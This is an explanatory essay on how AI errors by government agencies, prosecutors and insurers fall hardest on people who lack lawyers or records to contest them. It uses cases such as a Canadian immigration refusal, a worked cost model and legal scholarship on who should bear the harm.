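# AI errors by powerful institutions against people who cannot check them

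## What counts as an institutional AI error, and who can check it

In February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French biomedical researcher at McMaster University, saying that her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), the duties listed in the refusal letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which Adé had never done or claimed to do. The department disclosed in the same letter that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application.

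Government agencies, prosecutors, insurers and other large firms now use automated tools to read files, sort applicants, draft reasons for decisions and write court papers. An institutional AI error occurs when an AI system states something false, omits a material fact or puts a person in the wrong category, and the institution relies on the result. The definition requires reliance because a bad draft harms nobody if an official corrects it before it goes out. The affected person may be an applicant, a benefit claimant, a patient, a customer, a defendant or a litigant. Whether the error is corrected depends largely on who can find and prove it.

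It is often hard to tell whether AI caused a given mistake. In Adé's case, the department said that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline gets Adé's nationality wrong. The notice in the letter makes AI a likely source of the false duties but does not prove it. An invented citation does not prove that a chatbot wrote it either. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points to one in a US federal case from 2009. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Canadian refugee adjudicator relied on a "phantom" citation in taking away a man's refugee status. The institution was certainly responsible for the error, but the missing case alone does not show where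 the citation came from.

### How the errors arise

Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to produce more text, sometimes generate plausible falsehoods, such as a court case that does not exist. This is usually called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace it to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns which strings of words are probable, but arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern it can learn. They prove that, apart from some correction terms, the rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements as valid or invalid. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

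The other cause is how models are graded. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model to do well on these tests end up with a model that guesses. Like a birthday, a legal citation has a regular format, but a model can't work out from the format which volume and page belong to which case.

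Liu and colleagues sort false citations into five kinds: a citation to a case that doesn't exist, a real citation under another case's name, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a real case cited for something it does not hold. A database search can expose the first two, but someone has to read the case to catch the last. They also gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best release of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These rates are minimums because they count only missing cases and mismatched names. The series stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't cover the models in use a year later. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated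 on 17% to 33% of queries.

Invented content also gets into records that no court sees. Many British social workers use AI to transcribe meetings with people in care. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found invented or inaccurate content entering official care records, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. The charity CARE (2026) reports that some records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts.

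A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London council and made a copy of each with the gender swapped. Four models then summarised both versions. Swapping the gender made no difference to the summaries by Meta's Llama 3. Those by Google's Gemma emphasised men's physical and mental health more than women's, and more often understated women's needs. Councils allocate care according to need, so understating a woman's needs could mean she gets less care, though the experiment measured only wording, not allocation. Both models date from 2024, and their different results suggest that a council could detect this bias by testing a model before adopting it.

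Selecting what an official sees has a similar effect. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes Chinook, a tool that helps Canadian immigration officers review application information, organise files and prepare reasons. If the display in such a tool omits a document, the officer has to know to look for it.

Misclassification is even harder to notice because the output is only a label, such as high-risk instead of routine or fraudulent instead of honest. The Canadian department runs hundreds of thousands of temporary visa applications a year through automated sorting before an officer opens them, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The department says these tools are mainly rule-based and never refuse anyone. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration law specialist, argues that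 officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once it is flagged as high-risk. If she is right, a label can harm an applicant even though it doesn't formally decide the application.

Software can also apply a wrong rule, or a sound rule to wrong data, to thousands of people at once. Often this is rule-based automation, which isn't AI in today's sense because it follows instructions that people wrote and doesn't learn from data. Robodebt, for example, was an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging annual income across fortnights. Such cases are still relevant to AI errors because the people affected are in much the same position, facing a result worked out elsewhere that the institution treats as settled. Courts and inquiries have also had time to establish what went wrong. However, a bad rule repeats the same mistake in many files, so one successful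 challenge can expose the rest, whereas an invented job description may appear in only one file.

These problems are worse in mass decision-making, where an institution handles very large numbers of similar cases by standard procedure, with little time for each. US immigration courts completed 1,005,703 cases in fiscal year 2026, according to TRAC, which compiles the courts' records. Nobody has measured an AI error rate for those cases, but a rate of 1% would affect about 10,000 people.

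The standard safeguard is human review, in which an employee of the institution checks the tool's output before it takes effect. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, an IRCC briefing note, states that no automated system can refuse an application or recommend refusal, and that officers make every refusal after thorough review. Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary application. Reviewers can miss errors because they lack time or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Adé's refusal came with an assurance that an officer had verified all the generated content.

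### What a person needs in order to check

To check a decision, someone outside the institution first has to know that it used an AI tool, and Canadian visa applicants mostly do not. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants rarely learn how their file moved through the system, and that the records they can access contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a part. Adé's letter was apparently the first in which the department acknowledged using generative AI in a refusal. In British social care, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, it is unclear which models councils have deployed, so a woman who suspects that a summary understated her needs cannot look up how the model behind it performed.

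To check a decision, a person also needs a record of the reasons for it. In July 2025 the Canadian department began sending officers' notes with some refusals. The change covered only temporary-residence applications, and not those made through the department's new portal, according to CIC News' *Refused applicants will now get more transparency from IRCC*. The department may also withhold parts of the notes for security, privacy or other reasons, as Daily Hive's *Canada's immigration refusal letters will now explain why you're denied* reports. Adé, who had applied for permanent residence, could spot the mistake because the letter listed the duties. An applicant whose letter gives only a stock phrase about the purpose of travel has no such detail to check against the facts.

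Some errors take legal knowledge to spot. Anyone can tell that they have never wired a control circuit, but few people can tell that a precedent cited against them does not exist or holds the opposite of what the other side claims. People who represent themselves in court, called pro se litigants in the United States, are vulnerable to these errors. They have no access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can fabricate cases, as Liu and colleagues note.

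A litigant who finds an institution's error may still be unable to prove it, because they may not manage to put the fact that disproves the institution's claim in a form a judge can use. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a survey in which US federal chief judges and court clerks complained of pro se filings that left out material information or buried important facts in a long narrative. It also describes a mock online court study in which lay people reported legally relevant details less effectively than trained lawyers working from the same facts.

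People have to do all this before a deadline. Powell warns refused applicants that the time limits for going to court are short, and looking for a lawyer uses up some of that time. *Legal Representation in Immigration Court* (Kocher, 2026) reports that only 12% of people in US immigration courts have counsel at their first preliminary hearing, compared with 63% in cases that reach five or more hearings. Some of that rise probably occurs because cases without a lawyer can end early, so they are not counted in the later figure.

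The person also needs somewhere to take the complaint. An appeal is a request for a higher or separate body to overturn a decision. In reconsideration, the institution reviews its own decision. In judicial review, a court considers whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair. Adé's lawyer asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened the file. Ziaie Moayyed says that for most clients refused despite a complete application, judicial review is the only route left, and it is costly. Applicants have no formal way to challenge the sorting label itself.

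The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Prosecutors carry it in a criminal trial, but someone applying for a visa or benefit normally has to show that they qualify. A false entry in the file can therefore stand until the applicant shows that it is wrong.

Means-tested benefits go to people with little money, so few recipients could pay a professional to reconstruct an agency's calculation, especially after their payments have stopped. People who depend on social care may have trouble checking a document at all. The average age in Rickman's sample was 82.5, and the example texts mention dementia and poor short-term memory.

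### How many people have a lawyer

US courts classify immigration proceedings as civil, so the constitutional right to an appointed lawyer in criminal cases does not apply (Eagly 2025, *Access to Counsel in Immigration Court*). People who cannot afford a lawyer and cannot find free or low-cost help go without one. Figures from Kocher, TRAC and the Vera Institute of Justice's *Immigration Court Legal Representation Dashboard* show that the number of people without a lawyer depends on which cases are counted.

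| People in US immigration court | Share without a lawyer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pending cases, August 2026 | 49% | Vera Institute of Justice |
| Detained people facing deportation, August 2026 | 51% | Vera Institute of Justice |
| Cases completed in fiscal 2026, as of July | about 66% | Kocher |
| People ordered removed, 12 months to August 2026 | 67% | Vera Institute of Justice |
| People ordered removed, September 2026 | 76.6% | TRAC |

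The Vera Institute of Justice counts a person as represented if a lawyer ever entered an appearance in their case, so its figures may understate how many people face a given hearing alone. Children are not much more likely to have a lawyer. Over 57% of children facing deportation in the year to August 2026 had no attorney.

By Kocher's count, judges ordered removal in 78% of completed cases without an attorney and 27% of those with one from fiscal 2016 through 2025. It is hard to tell how much of this gap is due to the lawyers' work, because lawyers may choose the stronger cases. Also, 93% of the people whom judges ordered removed in their absence had no lawyer, so many of the losses involved no contest over the evidence.

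People without a lawyer are a large minority in the federal civil courts. Of the 303,563 civil cases filed in the year to September 2025, 89,971 (29.6%) were pro se, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District*. More than half of these were prisoners' petitions. Without prisoners' petitions, the pro se share is 16.7%, and it has been growing. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that self-represented plaintiffs made up 11.33% of non-prisoner civil filings before the release of ChatGPT and 16.94% after it. In the federal courts of appeals, pro se litigants filed 20,878 cases in fiscal 2025, half of all new cases, according to U.S. Courts.

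State courts handle far more people. About three-quarters of the roughly twenty million civil cases filed there each year have at least one self-represented party, according to studies that Lou and Shin cite. In New York eviction proceedings in 2013, 98% of tenants appeared without a lawyer.

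## How unequal ability to check moves the harm

A wrong decision stands only if it gets past two checks, one by the institution before it issues the decision and one by the affected person afterwards. A formula shows the effect when the institution reviews everyone's file equally well but some people are much less able to check decisions themselves.

### The formula

Suppose an institution makes N decisions of the same kind. A share e of them contain an error that would harm the affected person, and the institution catches a share r of those errors in time. The number of harmful errors that reach people is then N × e × (1 − r).

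The affected person can undo one of these errors only by noticing it, contesting it and winning. Call the chance of noticing d, the chance that someone who has noticed will contest c, and the chance that someone who contests will win w. All three happen with chance d × c × w, so:

Lasting errors = N × e × (1 − r) × (1 − d × c × w)

Because the chances multiply, people who do reasonably well at every step can still fail to undo most errors. With a 50% chance at each of three steps, they undo only one error in eight. Disputes over who should prevent or bear the harm are often about which of these chances to change.

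The share e counts only errors that go against the person. Few people appeal a mistake in their own favour. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that two groups can have the same overall error rate and fare very differently, because one group's errors mostly benefit it while the other's mostly penalise it.

A successful challenge helps only if the result is carried out. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which classifies the barriers to challenging algorithmic decisions, gives the example of a bureau that acknowledges an error but does not update the record. The problem long predates AI. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) cites a survey in which almost a third of consumers who had won in New York City's small claims court could not collect their money.

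### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An institution decides 10,000 applications from people with lawyers and 10,000 from people without. In each group, 5% of decisions contain a harmful error and the institution catches half of those, so 250 errors reach applicants in each group. Applicants with lawyers have a 0.8 chance of noticing an error, a 0.8 chance of contesting it and a 0.8 chance of winning. For applicants without lawyers, the chances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5.

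| | Represented | Unrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors that go out | 250 | 250 |
| Errors that applicants notice | 200 | 75 |
| Errors that they contest | 160 | about 23 |
| Errors that they get overturned | 128 | about 11 |
| Lasting errors | 122 | about 239 |
| Overturned decisions as a share of all decisions | 1.28% | 0.11% |

The institution treats both groups alike, yet the unrepresented applicants end up with almost twice as many lasting errors. Helping them with only one step would do little. If they all noticed their errors but their chances at the other steps stayed the same, about 212 errors would remain. If everyone who contested an error won, about 228 would remain.

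### Why the less able group looks better served

In this example, an institution that learns about its mistakes from successful challenges would see an error rate of 1.28% among represented applicants and 0.11% among unrepresented ones. The true rate of harmful errors in the decisions it sends out is 2.5% for both groups. The institution would wrongly conclude that errors were more than ten times rarer among unrepresented applicants, who are less able to check its decisions.

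The reversal rate, the share of contested decisions that are overturned, has the same flaw. If applicants contested only wrong decisions, the rate would be 80% for the represented group and 50% for the unrepresented. In practice, applicants also contest correct decisions. A low reversal rate can therefore mean that the institution is accurate, that many people appeal without good grounds, or that people with good grounds cannot prove them.

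Property taxes provide some evidence that people are not equally likely to contest errors. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of an algorithmic reform of home valuations, found that owners in neighbourhoods with larger minority populations were less likely to appeal and less likely to hire a professional to do it. Those who did appeal won somewhat larger reductions, which is consistent with owners appealing only when the overvaluation is obvious. Their success therefore tells us little about smaller overvaluations that nobody contested. The count of corrections was also incomplete, because each year a separate review board granted reductions to about 4% of properties with no appeal to the assessor.

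The same study shows that accuracy at the start matters because better valuations reach people who never appeal. The reform made the tax less regressive, and unequal appeals shifted some of the gains but did not cancel out that improvement.

Court records also leave out people who never learned enough to suspect an error. *Beyond Explanation* found that lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of 168 litigated cases, while opacity, meaning that people could not learn why a decision was made, accounted for only 7%. Because everyone in that sample had already noticed a problem and gone to court, the figures are better evidence about the chance of winning than about the chance of noticing an error.

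### The incentive to review

Suppose each overturned decision costs the institution $500 in staff time, legal fees and compensation. The institution could add a second review at $2 per decision, or $20,000 for each group. This would raise the share of errors it catches from 50% to 90%, so only 50 harmful errors per group would get past review.

The review would reduce overturned decisions from 128 to about 26 among represented applicants, saving the institution $51,200, and from about 11 to about 2 among unrepresented applicants, saving $4,500. An institution that counted only its own costs would pay for the review for represented applicants but not for unrepresented ones. Yet the review would prevent 191 lasting errors among unrepresented applicants, about twice the 98 it would prevent among represented ones.

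Errors occur in 5% of decisions, and the review stops an extra 40% of them. If applicants overturned every error that went out, at $500 each, the review would save 0.05 × 0.4 × $500, or $10 per decision. A $2 review therefore pays for itself only when applicants would overturn more than a fifth of the errors (d × c × w above 0.2). That share is 0.512 for the represented group and 0.045 for the unrepresented group. For the review to pay for itself in the unrepresented group, each overturned decision would have to cost the institution more than about $2,200.

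*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* similarly argues that the people who design automated tools may not suffer the consequences of errors that fall on disfavoured groups, whose members have fewer ways to complain or get redress. The incentive to catch errors is even weaker when a wrong refusal saves money. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim keeps the money unless someone overturns the decision, so catching more of these errors means paying more claims.

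Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, makes the case for relying on appeals. Litigants have information about mistaken decisions, and an appeals system uses it cheaply because the higher tribunal hears only some cases. The threat of appeal can also discourage bad decisions. But *Appeals Adjudicator Incentives* shows that this threat works less well when decision-makers are unsure whether anyone will appeal. Both benefits depend on people recognising errors and acting on them, which the unrepresented applicants in the example mostly cannot do.

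People who can't check a decision may still be protected if they share a process with people who can. If the institution has to choose one level of review for a mixed caseload, the second review becomes worthwhile for it once about a third of the applicants have lawyers. People without lawyers lack this protection when almost nobody in the programme has one, or when the institution can reserve extra scrutiny for files with a lawyer's name on them.

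The chances of noticing, contesting and winning can also change. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could let courts, legislators and the public examine large government records at much lower cost. If such tools raised each of the unrepresented group's three chances to 0.6, the group would overturn about 22% of errors, just enough to make the second review worth its cost. Helping affected people would then prevent errors as well as correct them. Caputo's proposal also depends on new legal duties for agencies to document and audit their AI systems.

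### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter's essay suggests why institutions tend to have the advantage. It distinguishes repeat players, such as insurers and prosecutors, who handle many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them, from one-shotters, such as accident victims and criminal defendants, who rarely go to court. Repeat players write the standard forms and keep the records that later become evidence. They also have access to specialists and can spread the cost of preparation over many cases.

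A one-shotter's claim may be too small to be worth enforcing. Someone who loses $300 to a wrong deduction and has an even chance of winning it back can expect to gain $150 by contesting it. If a lawyer would cost more than that, as one easily could, giving up is reasonable. Galanter suggested that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents "opt for resignation".

Repeat players can also influence which cases set precedents. Galanter cites a study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer could afford to spend, say, $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling that would help it in later disputes. It could settle the cases where the facts favoured the dealer. Similarly, an institution whose AI tool keeps making the same mistake could avoid a ruling on the tool by reopening the file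 of anyone who complains. It would correct that person's file and leave the other errors in place.

In Galanter's account, courts do little to offset these advantages because they wait for someone to bring a claim and then leave each side to find its own evidence, which favours the side with more money and information. Heavy caseloads add delay and cost, and push people to settle. He presented this as conjecture, and noted that some one-shotters are wealthy and some repeat players are poor. Lawyers who specialise in representing one-shotters can narrow the gap in expertise, but he thought they could not remove the repeat player's strategic advantages.

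### Administrative burden

Many people give up long before they reach a court. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan call the obstacles these people face administrative burdens, and divide them into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what a programme offers and how it works. Compliance costs include forms, documents, fees and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and fear. In the formula, learning costs mainly reduce the chance of noticing an error, while compliance and psychological costs make people less likely to contest it. Missing documents can also make them less likely to win.

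*Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) describes how Arkansas required people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to report their work. More than 18,000 people lost coverage. One study estimated that 95% of them were still eligible, because they were working or should have been exempt. Many had not known about the requirement, and those who tried to report faced an online-only system that was hard to use. A reporting rule caused these losses rather than an AI error, but the case shows that large numbers of people can lose something they are entitled to without managing to contest the loss.

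*Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues, 2019) describes many cases where such obstacles stop the people with most to gain from getting help. When US Social Security offices closed, for example, applications from eligible people fell most among groups that included those with less education and relatively low incomes. The paper reports mixed evidence for the theory, held by some economists, that obstacles direct help to those who value it most. On this view, people who do not contest a decision probably have little to lose, which may be true of some small errors.

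Christensen and colleagues argue that poverty, illness and cognitive decline in old age make people more likely to need help from the state, but also make it harder for them to plan, meet deadlines and spot mistakes. If few people contest decisions, that therefore does not mean little is at stake.

### Who can avoid the errors most cheaply

Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that when it is uncertain whether an activity is worth its cost to society, economic efficiency favours putting the cost on whoever is best placed to weigh it against the benefits. For accidents and pollution, that suggests the party who can avoid the harm most cheaply, often called the cheapest cost avoider.

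In the worked example, the second review stops 200 errors for $20,000, or $100 each. Applicants would struggle to do this as cheaply because none of them knows in advance whose decision is wrong. All 10,000 would have to check, which would cost $200,000 even at $20 each. Who can check more easily can depend on the error. An applicant has an easier time than the agency checking a fact that appears nowhere in the file, such as a job that ended last month. An agency's lawyers can check a precedent they cite more easily than a self-represented opponent can.

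Applicants are unlikely to buy the second review themselves, even when it is worth far more to them than its $2 cost. It lowers an unrepresented applicant's risk of a lasting error by 1.9 percentage points, which is worth about $95 to someone who would lose $5,000 from a wrong refusal. Calabresi and Melamed discuss the argument that if bargaining were free and everyone had perfect knowledge, people would reach an efficient arrangement whoever had the legal right at the start. But these applicants are thousands of strangers who do not know the error rate, and they would have to organise to buy a review from the agency that decides their cases.

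Leaving the loss with the affected person is also a legal choice. Calabresi and Melamed point out that when an accident victim gets no compensation, the state has given the injurer a right not to pay. They treat the distribution of wealth as a separate consideration in deciding who bears a cost. A society could therefore make institutions pay for errors against poor people even when those people could check more cheaply.

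### Limits of the model

Multiplying the three chances gives the right answer only if each one describes the people who reached that step, so it can mislead when the figures come from separate surveys. Suppose that 30% of all unrepresented applicants would notice an error, 30% would contest one and 50% would win if they did. If everyone who noticed an error would also contest it and win, they would overturn 75 of the 250 errors, instead of the 11 that multiplying gives. The gap between the groups would shrink, but 175 errors would remain, compared with 122 in the represented group. The chances also affect each other, since someone who expects to lose has less reason to contest.

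Error rates may also differ between groups. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* notes that tools for detecting child abuse and neglect rely on kinds of data that are more available for poorer families. This can lead to more errors against people who have fewer means to challenge them.

Counting lasting errors also misses the harm done before a correction. Herd and colleagues report that in 2020 an initial application for US disability benefits took five to six months on average. Someone who appealed a refusal waited about four more months for reconsideration, and longer if the case went to a judge. About a third of the people who received these benefits had to appeal to get them. In the worked example, the 128 represented applicants who win still bear the delay and the burden of contesting, and another 32 contest and lose.

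Finally, public bodies have no profit motive, but Herd and colleagues argue that they often have no direct measure of the burdens they impose and little incentive to reduce them. Officials also tend to get more blame for failures than credit for successes. In one study of rental assistance programmes, administrators underestimated how burdensome their programmes were, while paying close attention to fraud and possible federal audits. An agency in that position may work hard to prevent wrongful payments but overlook wrongful refusals.

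A public body's aims can also change in the affected person's favour. Galanter observed that what counts as a gain is less settled for a government agency than for a business, and that a court can redefine it by interpreting public policy. An agency might therefore adopt the second review because a court or legislature required it, even though it would cost more than it saved.

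## Four views on who should prevent or bear the harm

An agency, court or legislature could try to change any term in the formula for lasting errors. An agency could use AI to make fewer errors, which lowers e. A legislature could make the agency catch more of its errors, which raises r. A tribunal could keep AI out of its decisions. Public defenders and charities could give people AI tools that help them notice an error (d), contest it (c) and win (w). Many writers combine these approaches. Caputo, who argues for wider use of AI in government, also wants new legal duties for agencies. Danielle Citron, a law professor who called for such duties in 2008, also thinks agencies should leave some decisions to people.

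### AI with human review can improve mass decisions

Supporters of this view argue that an AI tool should be compared with the system it would join, in which hurried officials decide cases amid backlogs. Caputo argues that agencies handling cases in bulk already make many errors and often treat similar cases differently. Someone whose claim fails may get only a form letter citing obscure criteria.

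Caputo expects AI to help most with high-volume decisions that leave officials little discretion, such as whether a medical condition meets the legal definition of a disability. The official would still decide, but a tool trained on past decisions could flag files that need a closer look, point out evidence the official missed, and find similar cases that had different outcomes.

A more ambitious version would run these decisions through one or a few central systems. When a court orders an agency to fix an algorithm, the repair reaches every later case, whereas an appeal that corrects one biased official leaves thousands of others, and perhaps that one too, deciding as before. The agency could also estimate its error rate by checking a sample of decisions, without waiting for anyone to complain.

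In the worked example, a single software flaw harms 100 applicants without lawyers, each of whom has a 4.5% chance of getting the error overturned. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The agency could then correct all 100 errors by repairing the flaw and reopening the other files. If 100 officials had each made a separate mistake instead, applicants would get only four or five corrected. The shared flaw loses this advantage if the agency reopens only the successful applicant's file and doesn't repair the software.

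Caputo also argues that a language model could write a letter telling a disability claimant which medical evidence fell short, which jobs the agency thinks the claimant can still do, and what further evidence an appeal would need. Such letters would make claimants more likely to notice and contest errors, and would cost much less than letters written by staff. They would help only if they gave the real reasons for the decision. Caputo warns against explanations written afterwards to discourage appeals, and suggests checking their citations against the file and testing whether the stated reasons match how the system treats similar cases.

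The same service could help with the appeal by setting out the deadlines, the steps and the evidence that would strengthen the case. It would explain the process but not advise people on whether to appeal, because such advice could count as practising law without a licence. Caputo admits that the line between information and advice is blurry, but points out that legal aid organisations and court self-help centres already work with it every day.

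Caputo responds to the problem of hallucination by arguing that rates have been falling steadily and that officials probably make more false statements than people expect. The comparison with officials is fair, but Liu and colleagues found in tests of ChatGPT models that the rate for legal citations has not fallen steadily.

Governments that use these tools put more weight on the human reviewer. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Alex Norris said that the department's tool for summarising asylum interviews cannot decide a claim and that decision-makers must read all the evidence. Canada's immigration department says that officers make every refusal. Both rely on a high r.

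Caputo relies mainly on a lower error rate (e), but the gain also depends on r. If AI halved the error rate in the worked example from 5% to 2.5%, but reviewers trusted it so much that they stopped catching errors, 250 harmful errors would still reach each group. Caputo therefore wants agencies to audit random samples of reviewers' work and record how often they overrule the tool. An official who approves recommendations faster than anyone could read the files is not reviewing them. Caputo would also require officials to write out their own reasons for the highest-stakes decisions.

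Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had documented, tested and monitored its system and had it independently verified. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Few people without a lawyer could do that, so they would depend the most on the quality of the audits.

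### The institution should carry the burden

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes rule-based automation that predates agencies' use of language models. Programmers often changed the rules while translating them into code, without public debate. Colorado's benefits software applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, and asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. Systems in California and Texas ended people's benefits without telling them beforehand.

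The usual remedy is a hearing, where the claimant can present evidence to an impartial officer. Citron argues that automation weakens this remedy. A claimant who received no reasons for the decision doesn't know what to dispute, and the officer may assume the computer is right. The law disqualifies officers for personal connections to the parties, but not for excessive trust in software.

An expert could examine the code and explain its mistakes, but courts would probably refuse to require this because of the cost. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court decision that governs how much procedure an agency owes people, judges weigh the person's interest and the likely benefit of extra procedure against the government's interests, including the expense. Citron objects that judges would weigh the whole cost of the expert against the benefit to one claimant, even though fixing the software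 also helps everyone whose case it decides later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert costs $40,000 and the claimant stands to lose $5,000. The expense looks unreasonable for that claim alone, but if the same flaw would cost another 1,000 people $5,000 each, finding it would save about $5 million. Citron contrasts this with *Goss v. Lopez*, in which nine pupils challenged their temporary suspensions. The Court did not require full hearings, partly because schools would have had to pay for one at every future suspension, a recurring cost that a software repair does not have.

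Citron would have agencies look for errors before anyone complains. Their software would record the facts and rules behind each step, so that they could tell people why they decided against them. Hearing officers would receive training in automation bias and explain in detail how much they had relied on the computer. Vendors would publish their code. Agencies would test the software on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts, both before launch and whenever the policy changed. Most of these duties affect e and r, so they would also protect people who never contest a decision.

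Institutions could instead pay for the damage afterwards. In *Parratt v. Taylor*, prison guards negligently lost materials that a prisoner had ordered by mail. The Supreme Court held that the chance to claim damages later was enough, because the state could not have foreseen the guards' mistake. Citron replies that agencies know software contains mistakes, so they can act before it harms anyone. Damages also go only to people who notice the error, make a claim and win. They would protect everyone else only if the payments were large enough to make the institution improve its checks.

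Private firms also score people, for example on credit risk. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a wrong score.

Prosecutors already have stricter duties than other lawyers. How these duties apply to AI came into dispute in Nevada County, California, where prosecutors cited non-existent cases and later admitted that their errors bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*. In *Letter of Amici Curiae in Support of Petition for Review* (2025), twenty-two scholars, including Innocence Project co-founder Barry Scheck, asked the state's Supreme Court to take up the matter. They pointed out that prosecutors must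 correct false evidence once they know of it, and that misstating the law is misconduct even without bad faith. Prosecutors must also disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and the scholars quoted an earlier ruling that rejected the rule "prosecutor may hide, defendant must seek".

The scholars doubted that the ordinary process would expose such errors. Defence lawyers may not realise that a claim is false, courts may not check it independently, and most criminal cases end in a plea agreement with no further review. They wanted a referee who could obtain prosecutors' prompts and the AI tools' responses. They modelled this on an audit of Houston's police crime laboratory. The audit exposed poorly trained analysts and missing quality checks, and eventually led to an independent laboratory.

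According to Civil Rights Corps (2026), a legal non-profit that represents the defendant, public defenders argued in their own letter that invented legal authorities are especially dangerous for poor defendants, because prosecutors have great power and legal immunity and busy courts work at a chaotic pace.

The scholars also argued that the false citations would need attention even if AI had not produced them. A duty that applied only to AI errors would require proof that AI was involved, and only the institution knows which tools it used. A general duty to file accurate papers avoids this problem because it applies whether a chatbot or a lawyer made the error.

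The strongest objection to new duties is that they can produce paperwork without improving decisions. Caputo describes how US agencies already prepare long records in case someone sues. Officials took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, and had to write a 200-page explanation and process 700,000 public comments. Long records also favour organisations that can pay people to read them. An agency might meet a duty to test its software by writing a report that nobody outside the agency can evaluate, which would leave both e and r unchanged.

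### Some decisions should be closed to AI

Citron also argued in the article against automating some decisions, based on the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule fixes the outcome in advance, for example by refusing a benefit to anyone with savings above a certain sum. A standard, such as "undue hardship", requires someone to judge the particular case. The software of 2008 could apply only rules, so Citron argued that agencies should not automate decisions where people can raise circumstances nobody anticipated, or where the law says an official "may" act.

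Language models have weakened the technical part of this argument, since they can respond to an unusual plea. Citron also worried that agencies may come to prefer policies that are easy to automate, and that worry still applies. A legal services worker in Massachusetts told Citron that technology specialists there had talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

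*The Automated Administrative State* goes further, arguing that an agency undermines the case for its own authority when it hands its judgement to software. Agencies have their powers because they are supposed to bring expertise and flexibility to problems that legislatures cannot handle in detail. The article accepts that agencies need modern technology, but argues that they should adopt only tools that strengthen that expertise and flexibility. This standard might allow a search tool that helps an expert find evidence, but would rule out a tool that replaces the expert's judgement.

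Asylum decisions are a disputed case. In *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group argues that summarising an interview always leaves things out, and that the omissions affect what the decision-maker knows. A caseworker who doesn't check the summary against the whole transcript may never learn that something is missing, but checking it may mean saving little time.

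Open Rights Group adds that a model's behaviour can change when its supplier updates it or staff alter its instructions, so a successful trial may not show how the tool will perform a year later. The Home Office has said that it will not tell applicants when it uses these tools on their cases, so they have no particular reason to look for an omission. The organisation would rather the money went to more caseworkers and better training. It accepts that AI could serve the public with strong safeguards, but says these are lacking. Its argument therefore supports keeping language models out of asylum decisions for now, but not necessarily permanently.

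Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board has directed its members, who decide refugee claims, not to use AI in adjudication. A flat ban spares everyone from having to judge whether a member checked the output carefully enough. But it is hard to enforce, because readers cannot tell from a false citation whether a machine or a person produced it.

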